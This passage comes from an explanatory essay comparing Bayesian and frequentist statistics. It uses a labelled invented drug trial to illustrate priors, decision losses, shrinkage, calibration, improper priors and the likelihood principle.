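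Besides these requirements, the proof needs the equation to hold for all values of x, y and z, but a problem with finitely many claims produces only finitely many plausibilities. Halpern constructed a finite example, described in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, that meets both requirements with smooth functions but is not probability on another scale. One repair is to add irrelevant events, such as coin tosses, until the plausibilities fill the range from 0 to 1. Halpern doubts that this is a natural demand. Van Horn thinks it is, because a general system of reasoning should handle unrelated claims of any plausibility.

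Some critics reject the assumption that a single number is enough to express how plausible a claim is. Glenn Shafer, who developed a rival theory, considered someone who knows nothing about whether there is life around the star Sirius. If she treats "life" and "no life" as equally likely, life has a probability of 1/2. If she instead treats "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets" as equally likely, it has a probability of 1/3. Van Horn replies that the second list adds the information that life requires planets. The two answers therefore do not contradict each other, but the person still has to decide which list to start from.

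Savage's axioms concern preferences between actions. If a doctor prefers the drug to surgery and surgery to waiting, she should prefer the drug to waiting. If she would choose the drug whether or not a patient has diabetes, she should also choose it when she doesn't know whether he has it. A doctor who follows axioms of this type must act as if she had a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. According to Lindley, Savage set out to justify the statistical practice of his day and was surprised to find that he had undermined parts of it.

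These arguments support coherence but do not identify the right prior. The sceptic who gives the invented drug an 89% chance of reducing deaths and the colleague with a flat prior who says 96.6% are equally coherent. In a comment quoted in Error Statistics' *Philosophy of Statistics*, the statistician John Nelder wrote that he disagreed with little in Lindley's paper as a philosophy of "statistical mathematics". He thought statistical science was a different subject, concerned with what uncertain data imply about scientific theories.

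### Choosing whether to use the drug

One of the main practical attractions of the Bayesian approach is that it links inference to decisions. Sosa and colleagues state the rule, which is to choose the action with the smallest expected loss under the posterior.

Suppose that the invented drug costs $20,000 per patient and that a hospital is willing to spend $500,000 to prevent one death. Its loss is the cost of the drug plus $500,000 for each death. If, for simplicity, we treat the death rate under standard care as known, at 30 per 100 patients, the loss per 100 patients without the drug is 30 × $0.5 million = $15 million. With the drug, it is $2 million plus $0.5 million for each death. The hospital expects 22 deaths with the drug under the flat prior and 26.4 under the sceptical prior.

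| Prior | Expected loss with standard care | Expected loss with the drug | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $15.0 million | $13.0 million | Drug |
| Sceptical | $15.0 million | $15.2 million | Standard care |

At this price the choice depends on the prior. The sceptic would start using the drug if its price fell below about $18,000, and her colleague would pay up to $40,000. At $10,000 they would both use it, even though the trial's result was not significant, because the calculation does not use the p-value. With a loss of this form, it requires only the expected number of deaths and not the probability that the drug works.

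Lindley argues that statisticians should specify losses and let the error rates follow from them. Anyone who uses a test as a decision rule also weighs losses, as David Cox accepted, but only implicitly. Lindley acknowledges that his approach applies only to one decision-maker or to a group with a common purpose, which is a serious limit. Spiegelhalter lists at least five parties to the evaluation of a treatment, including the manufacturer, the investigators, the regulator and the patients. They have different beliefs and would assign different losses, which, as he points out, makes it hard to apply a method built around a single decision-maker.

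### Subjective and objective Bayesians

De Finetti, Savage and Lindley accepted that people may start from different priors. On this subjective view, a probability describes a relationship between a person and something she is uncertain about, so Lindley considers it incorrect to speak of *the* probability that the drug works. He does not think this makes science arbitrary. Scientists disagree when data are scarce, but in typical conditions coherent people who share enough data come to agree, and he thinks this consensus is what passes for objectivity.

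Jeffreys wanted two people with the same information to have the same probabilities. He and later objective Bayesians looked for formal rules for choosing a prior when little information is available. Jeffreys derived the prior from the statistical model so that the answer does not depend on the scale used for the unknown quantity. The physicist Edwin Jaynes chose the most spread-out distribution, as measured by entropy, that fits the stated facts. In 1979, José Bernardo introduced reference priors, which are designed to let the data contribute as much information as possible.

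Lindley had once been an objective Bayesian, but he came to think that total ignorance was not a usable idea. Suppose you know only that a number is a positive whole number, and you regard every value as equally likely. If you group the numbers as {1, 3, 2}, {5, 7, 4}, {9, 11, 6} and so on, one of the three numbers in each group is even, so the probability that your number is even is 1/3 whichever group it belongs to. If you instead group them as {2, 4, 1}, {6, 8, 3}, {10, 12, 5} and so on, the same reasoning gives 2/3. Lindley answered that nobody is ever this ignorant about a real quantity, because once you know what the number counts, some values are more plausible than others.

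The American statistician James Berger defends objective priors on more practical grounds. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2004), he concedes that a completely coherent objective system is out of reach and argues for good standard priors in particular problems. He had seen how hard it was to get subjective priors from experts. In a study of vehicle fuel efficiency with about 3,000 unknowns, his team asked engineers for their beliefs about the ones with practically no data. The engineers were statistically sophisticated and the team trained them extensively, but different engineers' distributions almost never overlapped.

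Berger also describes a case in which a standard prior worked well. A psychiatrist, Douglas Mossman, wanted a 95% interval for the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease. The disease's prevalence and the test's two error rates had all been estimated from small samples. Berger told him to give each of the three rates a Jeffreys prior, draw 10,000 values of each from its posterior, use Bayes' theorem to calculate the chance of disease from each set of three, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Mossman set this up in a spreadsheet in a few hours. In simulations with samples of 20, the intervals missed the true value between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Intervals from a standard log-odds method missed it between 0.2% and 4.4% of the time and tended to be longer.

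O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted choosing inflammatory words on purpose. Objective and subjective Bayesians may differ less in practice than that phrase suggests. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, compared Berger with the subjectivist Michael Goldstein and thought the two would very likely reach similar conclusions from the same data.

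### Hierarchical models

Many scientists use Bayesian software without holding a view on this dispute. Spiegelhalter examined a journal issue of ten papers that used Bayesian simulation methods. All ten used them to fit complex models, and only one paid any attention to an informative prior.

The models that attract such users are often hierarchical, which means that they treat several unknown effects as draws from a common distribution. Suppose that the 400 patients in the invented trial came from four hospitals, with 50 in each arm at each hospital. The overall difference is still −8 points, but the standard error at a single hospital is twice as large, 8.74 points. One option is to analyse each hospital alone, which gives very noisy estimates. Another is to assume that the drug works equally well everywhere. In a hierarchical model, each hospital has its own true effect, and these effects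 vary around a common mean with standard deviation τ (tau). If the common mean has a flat prior, the estimate for a hospital is a compromise:

hospital's estimate = overall mean + w × (hospital's own result − overall mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + 8.74²)

If τ is 4 points, w is 0.17, and the estimates move most of the way towards −8.

| Hospital | Own result (points) | Hierarchical estimate (points) |
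|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −10.1 |
| B | −10 | −8.3 |
| C | −4 | −7.3 |
| D | +2 | −6.3 |

Hospital D's result alone seems to show that the drug does harm. But it rests on one extra death among 100 patients, and the other hospitals' results suggest a benefit, so the model treats most of the difference as chance. A full analysis would also estimate τ. The four results vary only slightly more than expected by chance, which suggests that τ is small, but four hospitals provide little information about it. Spiegelhalter warns that choosing a default prior for this kind of variation is a special difficulty.

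According to Berger, Bayesian methods attract non-statisticians because they can combine very different sources of information and make many comparisons at once without a separate correction. These are good reasons to use Bayesian models, but they don't particularly support the idea that probability is personal belief. A user comparing hospitals, for example, can treat their common distribution as a description of how the hospitals differ.

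### Coherent beliefs that are wrong

Critics object that a person can be coherent and still badly mistaken. Before the invented trial, an enthusiast might believe that the drug prevents 20 deaths per 100 patients, with a standard deviation of only 1. After seeing a reduction of 8, he would correctly update his estimate to 19.4, and no bookmaker could make a Dutch book against him.

Lindley replies that data would eventually correct him. That is true, but if the true benefit is 8, bringing his estimate down to 8.2 would take a trial of about 400,000 patients. Someone who had given zero probability to benefits below 15 would never reach that estimate, however large the trial. Lindley therefore mentions a stricter version of the rules, known as Cromwell's rule, that allows certainty only about logical truths.

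Less extreme priors raise the same problem. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains that posterior probabilities have guaranteed long-run accuracy only if the true values vary according to the prior. It also shows that when the true value is fixed, no prior that spreads its probability over several values can keep this guarantee in general. For example, the sceptic's 95% intervals contain the true value in 99.6% of repeated trials if the drug does nothing, 76% if it prevents 8 deaths per 100 patients, and fewer than 1% if it prevents 20. The average over her prior is 95%, but anyone who thinks that large benefits are common would expect a lower average.

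Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, accepts the point. He argues that all Bayesian work is subjective and needs calibration as well as coherence. Calibration means that events a person calls 80% probable happen about 80% of the time. This is a reasonable answer, but calibration is an added requirement that does not follow from the betting argument, Cox's theorem or Savage's axioms.

### Models that omit the truth

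Bayes' theorem can only redistribute probability among the possibilities in the model. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews what happens when the truth is not one of them. As data accumulate, the posterior generally concentrates on the member of the model closest to the real process, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard index of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. Its credible intervals no longer have the right long-run coverage. More data can overcome a poor prior but generally do not repair a wrong model, even though the posterior still gets narrower.

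Lindley uses an example from physics to criticize frequentists. New measurements of the gravitational constant have usually fallen outside the confidence limits of earlier ones, because each laboratory's readings had a bias that its standard error did not include. A Bayesian whose model left out the bias would make the same mistake, growing more certain with each reading of a wrong value, the constant plus the bias. Lindley gives the bias a probability distribution too. The posterior for the constant then stays wide however many readings the laboratory takes, because repeating a biased measurement does not reveal the bias.

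That works for errors someone has thought of. Savage advised making a model as big as an elephant, and Lindley recommended the largest model the computer could handle. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of the difficulties but points out that even very complex models can be wrong. Many Bayesians therefore check a model against the data and expand it when it fits badly, as *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) recommends.

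Other researchers have changed the updating rule. In one version of generalised Bayesian inference, the analyst raises the likelihood to a power w below 1 before multiplying it by the prior, so that the data count for less. With w = ½, the invented trial's 400 patients carry the weight of 200, and the probability of a benefit under the flat prior falls from 96.6% to 90%. Another version replaces the likelihood with a measure of fit that gives less influence to extreme observations. Jewson shows that these updates can still be justified as a compromise between staying close to the prior and fitting the data. But the analyst has to choose w, and a single value cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every unknown in a model. Several of the methods he reviews set w so that the credible intervals cover the target value at the stated rate in repeated samples, which is the frequentist standard.

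## The case that the two are compatible

Choosing w so that credible intervals have good frequentist coverage mixes the two philosophies, and many statisticians are comfortable with that. They think the schools disagree mainly about what probability means, and that careful people on either side usually reach the same conclusions. Jeffreys came to a similar view after years of argument with Fisher. In 1934 Fisher suggested that they analyse the same puzzles and compare results. Three years later Jeffreys wrote to him that they would disagree about a particular case only "once in a blue moon", and that when they did, both would be a bit doubtful. Van Dongen, van Doorn and colleagues (2019) quote the letters in *Multiple Perspectives on Inference for Two Simple Statistical Scenarios*.

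In *Philosophical or empirical incommensurability of frequentist versus Bayesian thinking* (2021), David Trafimow, whose journal banned p-values, uses the example of estimating the share of white balls in an urn to explain when the two schools will disagree. If researchers have a million earlier random draws and ten new ones, both schools will use all of them. If they have ten new draws and only a report that whoever filled the urn likes white balls, a Bayesian would use the report but a frequentist would not. With a million new draws, the report would hardly matter to either. Trafimow adds that someone can consistently accept the frequentist meaning of probability and still use a Bayesian estimate because it is more accurate.

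### Why the numbers match

In the invented trial, the flat-prior probability that the drug reduces deaths is 0.966 and the one-sided p-value is 0.034. These add up to 1, and some algebra shows why. Let b be the true benefit in deaths prevented per 100 patients, let c be any possible value of b, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

A frequentist fixes the true benefit at c. The observed benefit then follows a bell curve centred on c with a standard deviation of 4.37, so

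P(observed benefit < 8, if b = c) = Φ((8 − c) / 4.37)

A Bayesian with a flat prior fixes the observed benefit at 8. The true benefit then follows a bell curve centred on 8 with the same standard deviation, so

P(b > c, given an observed benefit of 8) = Φ((8 − c) / 4.37)

The right-hand sides are identical because the height of the curve depends only on the distance between the true and observed values, which is the same in both directions. With c = 0, the frequentist expression is one minus the one-sided p-value, or 0.966. With c = 4, both expressions equal 0.82, which is both the severity of the claim that the benefit exceeds 4 points and the claim's flat-prior probability.

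This identity requires a normal estimate, a standard error that does not depend on the true effect, a sample size fixed in advance and a prior that is flat over the whole line. Kass (2011), in *Statistical Inference*, shows that the prior does not have to be exactly flat. He takes 49 observations with a known standard deviation of 1 and an average of 10.2, which give a 95% confidence interval of 10.2 ± 2/7. With a normal prior, the credible interval is practically the same as long as the prior's variance is much larger than 1/49 and its mean is not extreme. The sceptical prior in the invented trial does not meet this condition, because its variance is 16 and the estimate's is 19. The sceptic's probability of benefit is therefore 89% rather than 96.6%.

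### What more data does

With enough data, the two approaches can agree even if the prior is not nearly flat. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, as the sample grows, the posterior approaches a normal curve centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. The curve's standard deviation approaches the standard error of that estimate, so a 95% credible interval ends up with about 95% coverage. The theorem covers most ordinary models with a fixed number of unknowns, provided that the model is correct, the true value is not on the edge of the possible range and the prior gives some probability to values near the true value.

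The logarithm of the posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior plus a constant. Every new patient adds a term to the log-likelihood, but the prior enters only once. Near its peak, a smooth log-likelihood looks like an upside-down parabola, and *e* raised to such a parabola is a bell curve. The curve's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients, until the prior barely changes across it and has nearly the same effect as a flat prior.

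The table shows the invented trial with the same death rates and more patients. The last column gives the share of repeated trials in which the sceptic's interval would contain the true value if the drug prevented 8 deaths per 100 patients.

| Patients | 95% confidence interval | Sceptic's 95% credible interval | Coverage of the sceptic's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −16.6 to +0.6 | −9.4 to +2.1 | 76% |
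| 4,000 | −10.7 to −5.3 | −9.7 to −4.6 | 91% |
| 40,000 | −8.9 to −7.1 | −8.8 to −7.1 | 95% |

The theorem does not specify how many patients are enough. Few trials enrol 40,000, so the two schools can still disagree about a particular trial even though they agree about the limit.

### Wald's theorem and shrinkage

Frequentist decision theory also leads to Bayesian methods. In the 1940s Abraham Wald judged a rule for making decisions from data by its risk, which is the average loss it would cause over repeated samples, calculated separately for each possible true value. A rule is inadmissible if another rule's risk is never higher and sometimes lower. Wald's complete class theorem shows that, under fairly general conditions, every admissible rule is the best choice for a Bayesian with some prior, or a limit of such rules. Frequentists who avoid inadmissible rules therefore use Bayesian rules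 or limits of them, though they don't have to believe the prior.

For example, suppose we estimate the invented drug's effect by multiplying the observed difference by a number w, and the loss is the square of the error. The risk is

w² × 4.37² + (1 − w)² × θ²

With w = 1, the ordinary estimate, the risk is 19.1 whatever the true effect. With w = 1.2, the risk is at least 27.5, so nobody should use that rule. The sceptic's posterior mean, with w = 0.456, has a risk of 4.0 if the drug does nothing and 22.9 if it prevents 8 deaths per 100 patients. Its risk is lower than the ordinary estimate's whenever the true effect is smaller than about 7.1 points in either direction. Even a strict frequentist could prefer it after deciding that large effects are rare.

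But admissibility is a weak requirement. A rule that always estimates "8 deaths prevented", whatever the data, is admissible because no other rule has zero error when the true benefit is 8. Wald's theorem connects admissible frequentist rules to priors without showing which prior is reasonable.

Charles Stein made a more surprising discovery in 1956. Suppose researchers estimate three or more unknown means, each from a normal measurement with the same known standard error, and add up the squared errors. The ordinary estimates are then inadmissible. In 1961 Willard James and Stein published a formula that has a lower total risk whatever the true means are. A version for four or more means pulls each result towards the average:

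estimate = average + (1 − (k − 3)σ² / S) × (own result − average)

Here k is the number of means, σ is the standard error of each result and S is the sum of squared distances from the average. For the four hospitals in the invented trial, σ² is 76.3 and S is 264, so each hospital's result keeps 71% of its distance from the average.

| Hospital | Own result | James–Stein estimate | Hierarchical estimate (τ = 4) |
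|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −16.5 | −10.1 |
| B | −10 | −9.4 | −8.3 |
| C | −4 | −5.2 | −7.3 |
| D | +2 | −0.9 | −6.3 |

The James–Stein formula does not include a prior, but in the 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris explained it as a hierarchical model that estimates its prior from the data. If the hospitals' true effects vary with variance τ², their observed results should vary with variance τ² + σ², so the spread of the results gives information about τ. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. With only four hospitals, the formula shrinks the results less than it would with many hospitals and a similar spread.

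Shrinkage is probably the best example of the two schools learning from each other. Bayesians can justify it with a prior, and frequentists with a guarantee about risk, though the guarantee covers only the total error across all the estimates. If one hospital really is exceptional, shrinkage makes its estimate worse, and the improvement in the total may not matter to its patients.

### Bayesian inference with frequentist checks

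Some statisticians use the two approaches for different tasks. Little (2011), in *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular*, argues that Bayesian methods are better for drawing conclusions under a given model, and frequentist methods are better for assessing the model itself. Given a model and a prior, Bayes' theorem leads to one answer. Frequentist theory provides criteria for judging methods but often does not determine which method to use. For instance, when two normal populations have different unknown variances, no procedure for comparing their means has exactly the stated coverage for all parameter values. But a strict Bayesian who never calculates error rates has no built-in protection against a bad model.

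Little took this division from George Box and Donald Rubin. In 1980 Box split the joint probability of the data and the unknowns into two factors:

p(y, θ | model) = p(y | model) × p(θ | y, model)

Box used the last factor, the posterior, for inference. He tested the model and prior with the factor p(y | model), which describes the data they predicted before anyone saw the results.

The enthusiast was almost sure that the invented drug prevents 20 deaths per 100 patients, and his prior had a standard deviation of 1. Before the trial, his model predicts an observed benefit of 20 with a standard deviation of 4.5. Only 0.7% of results would be at least as far from 20 as the actual result of 8. Box's check, a simple frequentist test, therefore gives him a strong reason to doubt his prior, even though his beliefs were coherent. The same check gives 18% for the sceptic, which is unremarkable.

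Box's check does not work with a flat prior, which makes no definite prediction about the data. In 1984 Rubin proposed simulating new data from the fitted model instead, an approach now called a posterior predictive check. He advised people who analyse real data to be "Bayesian in principle" but to check their probabilities against how often events happen. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), he still has no doubt that Bayes works in principle, but says that "it can be so hard" and that frequentist evaluations are necessary because the models are incorrect.

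Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe how such checks improved a model of American voting. They started with a model in which states differed in how Republican they were, but income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich states such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, they had to expand the model again to include ethnic groups. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

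Gelman and Shalizi conclude that good Bayesian practice resembles Mayo's severe testing more than it resembles the usual Bayesian philosophy. They treat the prior as a testable part of the model, used to make estimates more stable, rather than as a record of anyone's beliefs. Few statisticians believe their model is exactly true, so their honest prior probability for the whole model would be zero. Gelman and Shalizi have met Bayesians who refused to check their models because subjective models "neither could nor should be tested".

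Posterior predictive checks can miss problems because they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. With a flat prior, simulated results for the invented trial centre on a benefit of exactly 8, so a check of the overall benefit can never fail. An analyst would learn more by checking something the model did not fit directly, such as how much the results vary between hospitals. Susie Bayarri and James Berger questioned whether the checks have enough power and proposed alternatives. Still, they argued in 2004 that the frequentist and Bayesian approaches need each other, and that the philosophical debate should continue.

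Medical statisticians now use the same division of labour. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (Liu, Warren and colleagues, 2025) studies trials that assign whole clinics, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of clinics with 20 patients and clinics with 180, and the treatment prevents 2 deaths per 100 patients in the small clinics and 10 per 100 in the large ones. The average benefit is 6 deaths prevented per 100 patients if every clinic counts equally, but 9.2 if every patient does. The treatment coefficient in a standard hierarchical model may estimate neither average, because the model weights clinics in a way that nobody chose.

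Liu and colleagues fit a Bayesian model and then adjust its results to target whichever average the researchers want. They prove that the adjusted estimate approaches the right value as the number of clinics grows, even if the model of patients' outcomes is wrong. They construct the interval by combining posterior samples with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole clinics to measure how much the estimate varies. They judge the interval by its frequentist coverage.

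Under this compromise, frequentists have to accept priors as tools, and Bayesians have to set aside a coherent analysis when its error rates are poor. The compromise also weakens the simplest argument for Bayesian inference, which is that it gives a doctor the probability of a benefit. The 96.6% for the invented drug is then a probability within a model that the statistician may regard as only a useful approximation.

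Kass, who calls his position "statistical pragmatism", thinks the same is true of frequentist results. In his view, confidence intervals and posteriors both describe what would follow if the data behaved like random draws from the model, and the gap between model and data is an equal problem for both schools. He is also willing to say, without mentioning a long run, that a confidence interval has a 95% probability of covering the true value, as a theoretical statement about a random sample. That reading works for the invented trial but is less helpful for Porter's particle search, in which a 95% interval contained only impossible values.

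### Four teams and two data sets

Van Dongen and colleagues tested whether choosing frequentist or Bayesian methods changes conclusions. They gave four teams of statisticians the same two data sets, asked each for an analysis and interpretation of about 300 words, and then had them discuss the results by email.

One data set concerned cetirizine, an allergy drug. Of 181 women who took it in pregnancy, 14 had babies with birth defects (7.7%), compared with 97 of 1,685 women who did not (5.8%). The other came from a study of 13 people with a history of post-traumatic stress disorder, which tested whether those with more activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, felt more stress. The study reported a correlation of 0.56 with a p-value just below 0.05.

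Two teams used frequentist methods. Gronau, van Doorn and Wagenmakers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Andrew Gelman worked alone and emphasised estimation and prior information.

| Team | Cetirizine and birth defects | Amygdala activity and stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lakens and Hennig | p = 0.37; 95% interval from 2 points fewer defects to 6 points more | p = 0.047, before any correction for other comparisons |
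| Morey and Homer | p = 0.29; odds 37% higher, and possibly 124% higher | 95% interval for the correlation from 0.01 to 0.85 |
| Gronau, van Doorn and Wagenmakers | Bayes factor of 1.8 in favour of harm | Bayes factor of 3.9 in favour of a positive correlation |
| Gelman | 2 points more defects, standard error 2 | Slope of 0.6 on logarithmic scales, standard error 0.4 |

All four teams judged both data sets inconclusive, or likely to be. A researcher following the 0.05 rule would have declared a finding from the stress data, but the frequentist teams declined to do so. Lakens and Hennig pointed out that the original researchers had compared many measures, and Morey and Homer said that 13 people were too few to check the assumptions. The Bayes factor of 3.9 would raise an even chance of a positive correlation to 80%, which the Bayesian team called modest support.

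This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for compatibility. The organisers avoided data so clear that everyone would agree. Hennig wondered whether the teams would have differed more over data that did not let them "sit on the fence", and Morey noted that none of them had a stake in the answers, unlike most researchers who publish an analysis. The teams also did not have to make a decision. Gelman guessed that most such drugs are associated with a change of less than one percentage point in the rate of defects, and thought the data added little to that guess. Morey and Homer could not rule out about 6 extra defects per 100 pregnancies. A doctor advising a pregnant woman might act differently on those two readings, even though both teams called the data inconclusive.

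The email discussion soon turned to first principles and was heated despite the agreement about the data. Wagenmakers accused frequentists of using "Bayes by stealth" to learn from data, by informally updating their beliefs after seeing a p-value. Lakens thought that analysts might vary more within the two schools of statistics than between them. He said that it would make almost no difference to his department's work if everyone switched to the other school, but that using statistics more thoughtfully would help a lot.

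### Where the agreement ends

In small samples, Bayesian and frequentist methods can give different answers, and so can two methods from the same school. Suppose the invented trial had only 20 patients, ten in each arm, and that four died on standard care and one on the drug. The normal approximation with a flat prior gives a 95% probability of benefit. An exact Bayesian calculation with uniform priors on the two death rates gives 93%. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of dividing the five deaths between the arms, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.15, and one minus that is 85%. With the original 400 patients, the three methods differ by only about one percentage point. But Little points out that the usual intervals for normal regression match Bayesian ones exactly at any sample size if the prior is uniform on the coefficients and on the logarithm of the variance.

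Another problem arises when the true value lies on the edge of the possible range. The variation between hospitals, τ, cannot be negative, and it is exactly zero if the drug works equally well everywhere. The usual 95% credible interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior below its lower end, so with a smooth prior it never contains zero. Its coverage when τ is zero is therefore 0%, however many hospitals take part. The signal in Porter's particle search cannot be negative either. When the detector records nothing, a flat prior over non-negative signals gives a 95% probability that the signal is below 3.0, while Garwood's interval lies entirely below zero.

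The Bernstein–von Mises theorem also assumes that the number of unknowns stays fixed as the data grow. Suppose a drug has no effect at any of 100 hospitals, and each hospital's estimate of the effect has a standard error of 1. A researcher wants to estimate the sum of the squared true effects, which is zero. By chance alone, the squared estimates will add up to about 100. A flat prior for each hospital adds another 100 for the uncertainty about the true effects, so the posterior centres on about 200, with a 95% interval from roughly 150 to 250. Each hospital's own interval still has the right coverage, but together the flat priors amount to a strong claim that the effects are large. Stein published an example of this kind in 1959.

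Many unknowns can mislead frequentists too. If a laboratory measures each of 1,000 blood samples twice, maximum likelihood estimates the variance of the measurement error at about half its true value, and more samples do not help. Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this problem in 1948. Frequentists can fix it with a simple correction and Bayesians with a suitable prior, but neither school can rely on its default method.

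When the model is wrong, frequentist and Bayesian analyses may agree and both be wrong. Suppose a trial assigns treatment by clinic, with 20 clinics of 20 patients each, and the correlation between patients at the same clinic is 0.05. An analyst who treats all 400 patients as independent will underestimate the standard error by a factor of 1.4. Nominal 95% intervals will cover the true effect about 84% of the time, whether the analyst calls them confidence intervals or flat-prior credible intervals.

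### Priors that do not add up to one

A flat prior over the whole number line is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite instead of one. Bayes' theorem can still produce an ordinary-looking posterior, as it did for the invented trial. But Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, study cases in which such a posterior contradicts the model that produced it.

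Their main example is the "Flatland" paradox, which Mervyn Stone introduced in 1976. A four-sided die has faces marked a, A, b and B. Someone tosses it an unknown number of times and writes down the letters, but adjacent A and a cancel, as do adjacent B and b. The remaining string of letters is the unknown θ. The person then tosses the die once more, applies the same rule, and shows a statistician the final string, x. The statistician has to infer whether the last toss canceled a letter or added one.

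For any θ with at least one letter, exactly one of the four faces cancels its last letter, so the probability of cancellation is 1/4. Suppose the statistician sees x = ab. The earlier string could have been a, with the last toss adding b, or it could have been aba, abA or abb, with the last toss cancelling the final letter. Each of these four strings had a 1/4 chance of producing ab, so under a flat prior they are equally probable, and the posterior probability of cancellation is 3/4. The same argument applies to every x with at least one letter.

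The statistician therefore always gives a probability of at least 3/4 that the last toss cancelled a letter, although the actual probability is at most 1/4 for any true string. She would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a letter was cancelled, and would lose at least 45 cents per ticket on average. This happens because her prior treats all strings alike. There are 4 strings of one letter, 12 of two and 36 of three, so such a prior heavily favours long ones.

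This cannot happen with a proper prior. Averaging the 1/4s over the prior gives the overall probability of cancellation, and averaging the posterior probabilities over the data must give the same number. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié use this fact to prove that no proper prior gives a posterior close to the flat-prior posterior in Flatland. For any proper prior, the two posteriors differ by at least 0.5 on average, on a scale where 1 means complete disagreement.

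Their general theorem rules out this strong kind of contradiction if a sequence of proper priors produces posteriors that get ever closer to the posterior from the improper prior, on average over the data those proper priors predict. The flat prior in the invented trial meets this condition. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100 points gives a posterior mean of −7.98, compared with −8 under the flat prior, and wider normal priors come closer still.

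A prior that passes the test can still produce a conflict. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié consider a single normal measurement with a standard error of 1 and a prior proportional to 1 + *e*^θ, which passes. The measurement falls below the true value half the time, whatever that value is. But the posterior probability that the measurement is below the true value is greater than one half for every possible measurement, though only slightly for very low ones.

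### The case against unification

Ryan Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, objects to unifying the schools because he thinks it gives everyone "permission to ignore disagreements and inconsistencies". He quotes the statistician Donald Fraser, who was embarrassed that a discipline central to science has two approaches that "frequently give substantially different answers to the same problems". Fraser's "frequently" contrasts with Jeffreys' "once in a blue moon". Efron, whose own work did much to bring the schools together, wrote in 2013 that using Bayes' theorem without prior information was perhaps the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference.

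Martin supports his objection with the false confidence theorem, which Balch and colleagues published in 2019. The theorem applies to any method that turns data into a probability distribution for a continuous unknown. For any probability threshold we set for believing a hypothesis, and any frequency below 100%, some false hypothesis will reach the threshold at least that often across repeated samples, and choosing a better prior does not prevent this.

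Suppose the true benefit in the invented trial is exactly 8 points, and consider the false claim that it differs from 8 by more than 0.1. Under the flat prior, the range from 7.9 to 8.1 never has a posterior probability above 1.8%, so the false claim gets at least 98% whatever the trial finds. A Bayesian can reasonably reply that nobody asks such questions, and that a narrow range ought to have a low probability. Martin answers that the size of a range has no bearing on whether the truth lies in it, and that the same problem affects less contrived hypotheses. The 100 hospitals are a more worrying case, because when the drug does nothing, the false claim that the squared effects add up to more than 150 typically gets a probability of about 98%.

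Martin instead gives each hypothesis a plausibility, which does not obey the ordinary rules of probability. The plausibility of a single value is its p-value, and that of a range is the highest plausibility of any value in it. For the invented drug, "no benefit" has a plausibility of 0.067 and "some benefit" has a plausibility of 1. A 95% confidence interval contains the values whose plausibility is above 0.05. Martin teaches this interpretation in introductory courses and says students like it. This reading gives p-values a meaning close to the one many researchers already want, while keeping their error rates.

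The false confidence theorem is a good reason not to treat every posterior probability as reliable in the long run, but frequentist and Bayesian answers still agree in practice on simple problems. Martin notes that his method often reproduces the classical answer exactly. His method also gives somewhat less precise answers. A doctor who asks how likely the drug is to reduce deaths gets a range from 93.3% to 100% instead of 96.6%, and a hospital comparing costs gets no single expected number of deaths.

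## Does the plan of a study matter once the data are in?

The p-values and flat-prior probabilities for the invented trial matched partly because the doctors fixed the number of patients in advance. If they had been free to stop early, the p-value would also have depended on what they would have done with different results. A posterior usually does not depend on this, and frequentists and Bayesians each consider the other's position a serious mistake.

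### Twelve tosses of a coin

Suppose a researcher suspects that a coin favours heads. She tosses it 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails, with a tail on the last toss. To calculate a one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair, we need to know why she stopped there.

If she had planned 12 tosses, the results at least as extreme as hers are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads:

p = (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.073

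If she had planned to stop at the third tail, a result is at least as extreme when the third tail takes 12 tosses or more. This happens when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails:

p = (1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048 = 0.033

The result is significant at the 5% level under one plan and not under the other, although the tosses are the same.

Let θ be the coin's chance of heads. The probability of 9 heads and 3 tails is 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the 12-toss plan and 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the third-tail plan. The factors 220 and 55 count the possible orders of the tosses, and there are fewer under the third-tail plan because the last toss has to be a tail. These factors cancel in Bayes' theorem, so with a uniform prior on θ, the probability that the coin favours heads is 95.4% under either plan.

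The likelihood principle generalises this. If two experiments on the same unknown quantity produce proportional likelihood functions, researchers should draw the same conclusions about that quantity from both. P-values violate the principle, as the coin example shows. Peña and Berger (2017) point out in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* that some objective Bayesian methods violate it too. Jeffreys's rule, for example, derives the prior from the statistical model, which includes the sampling plan. It gives a 96.1% probability that the coin favours heads if the researcher planned 12 tosses, and 97.5% if she planned to stop at the third tail.

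### Birnbaum's argument

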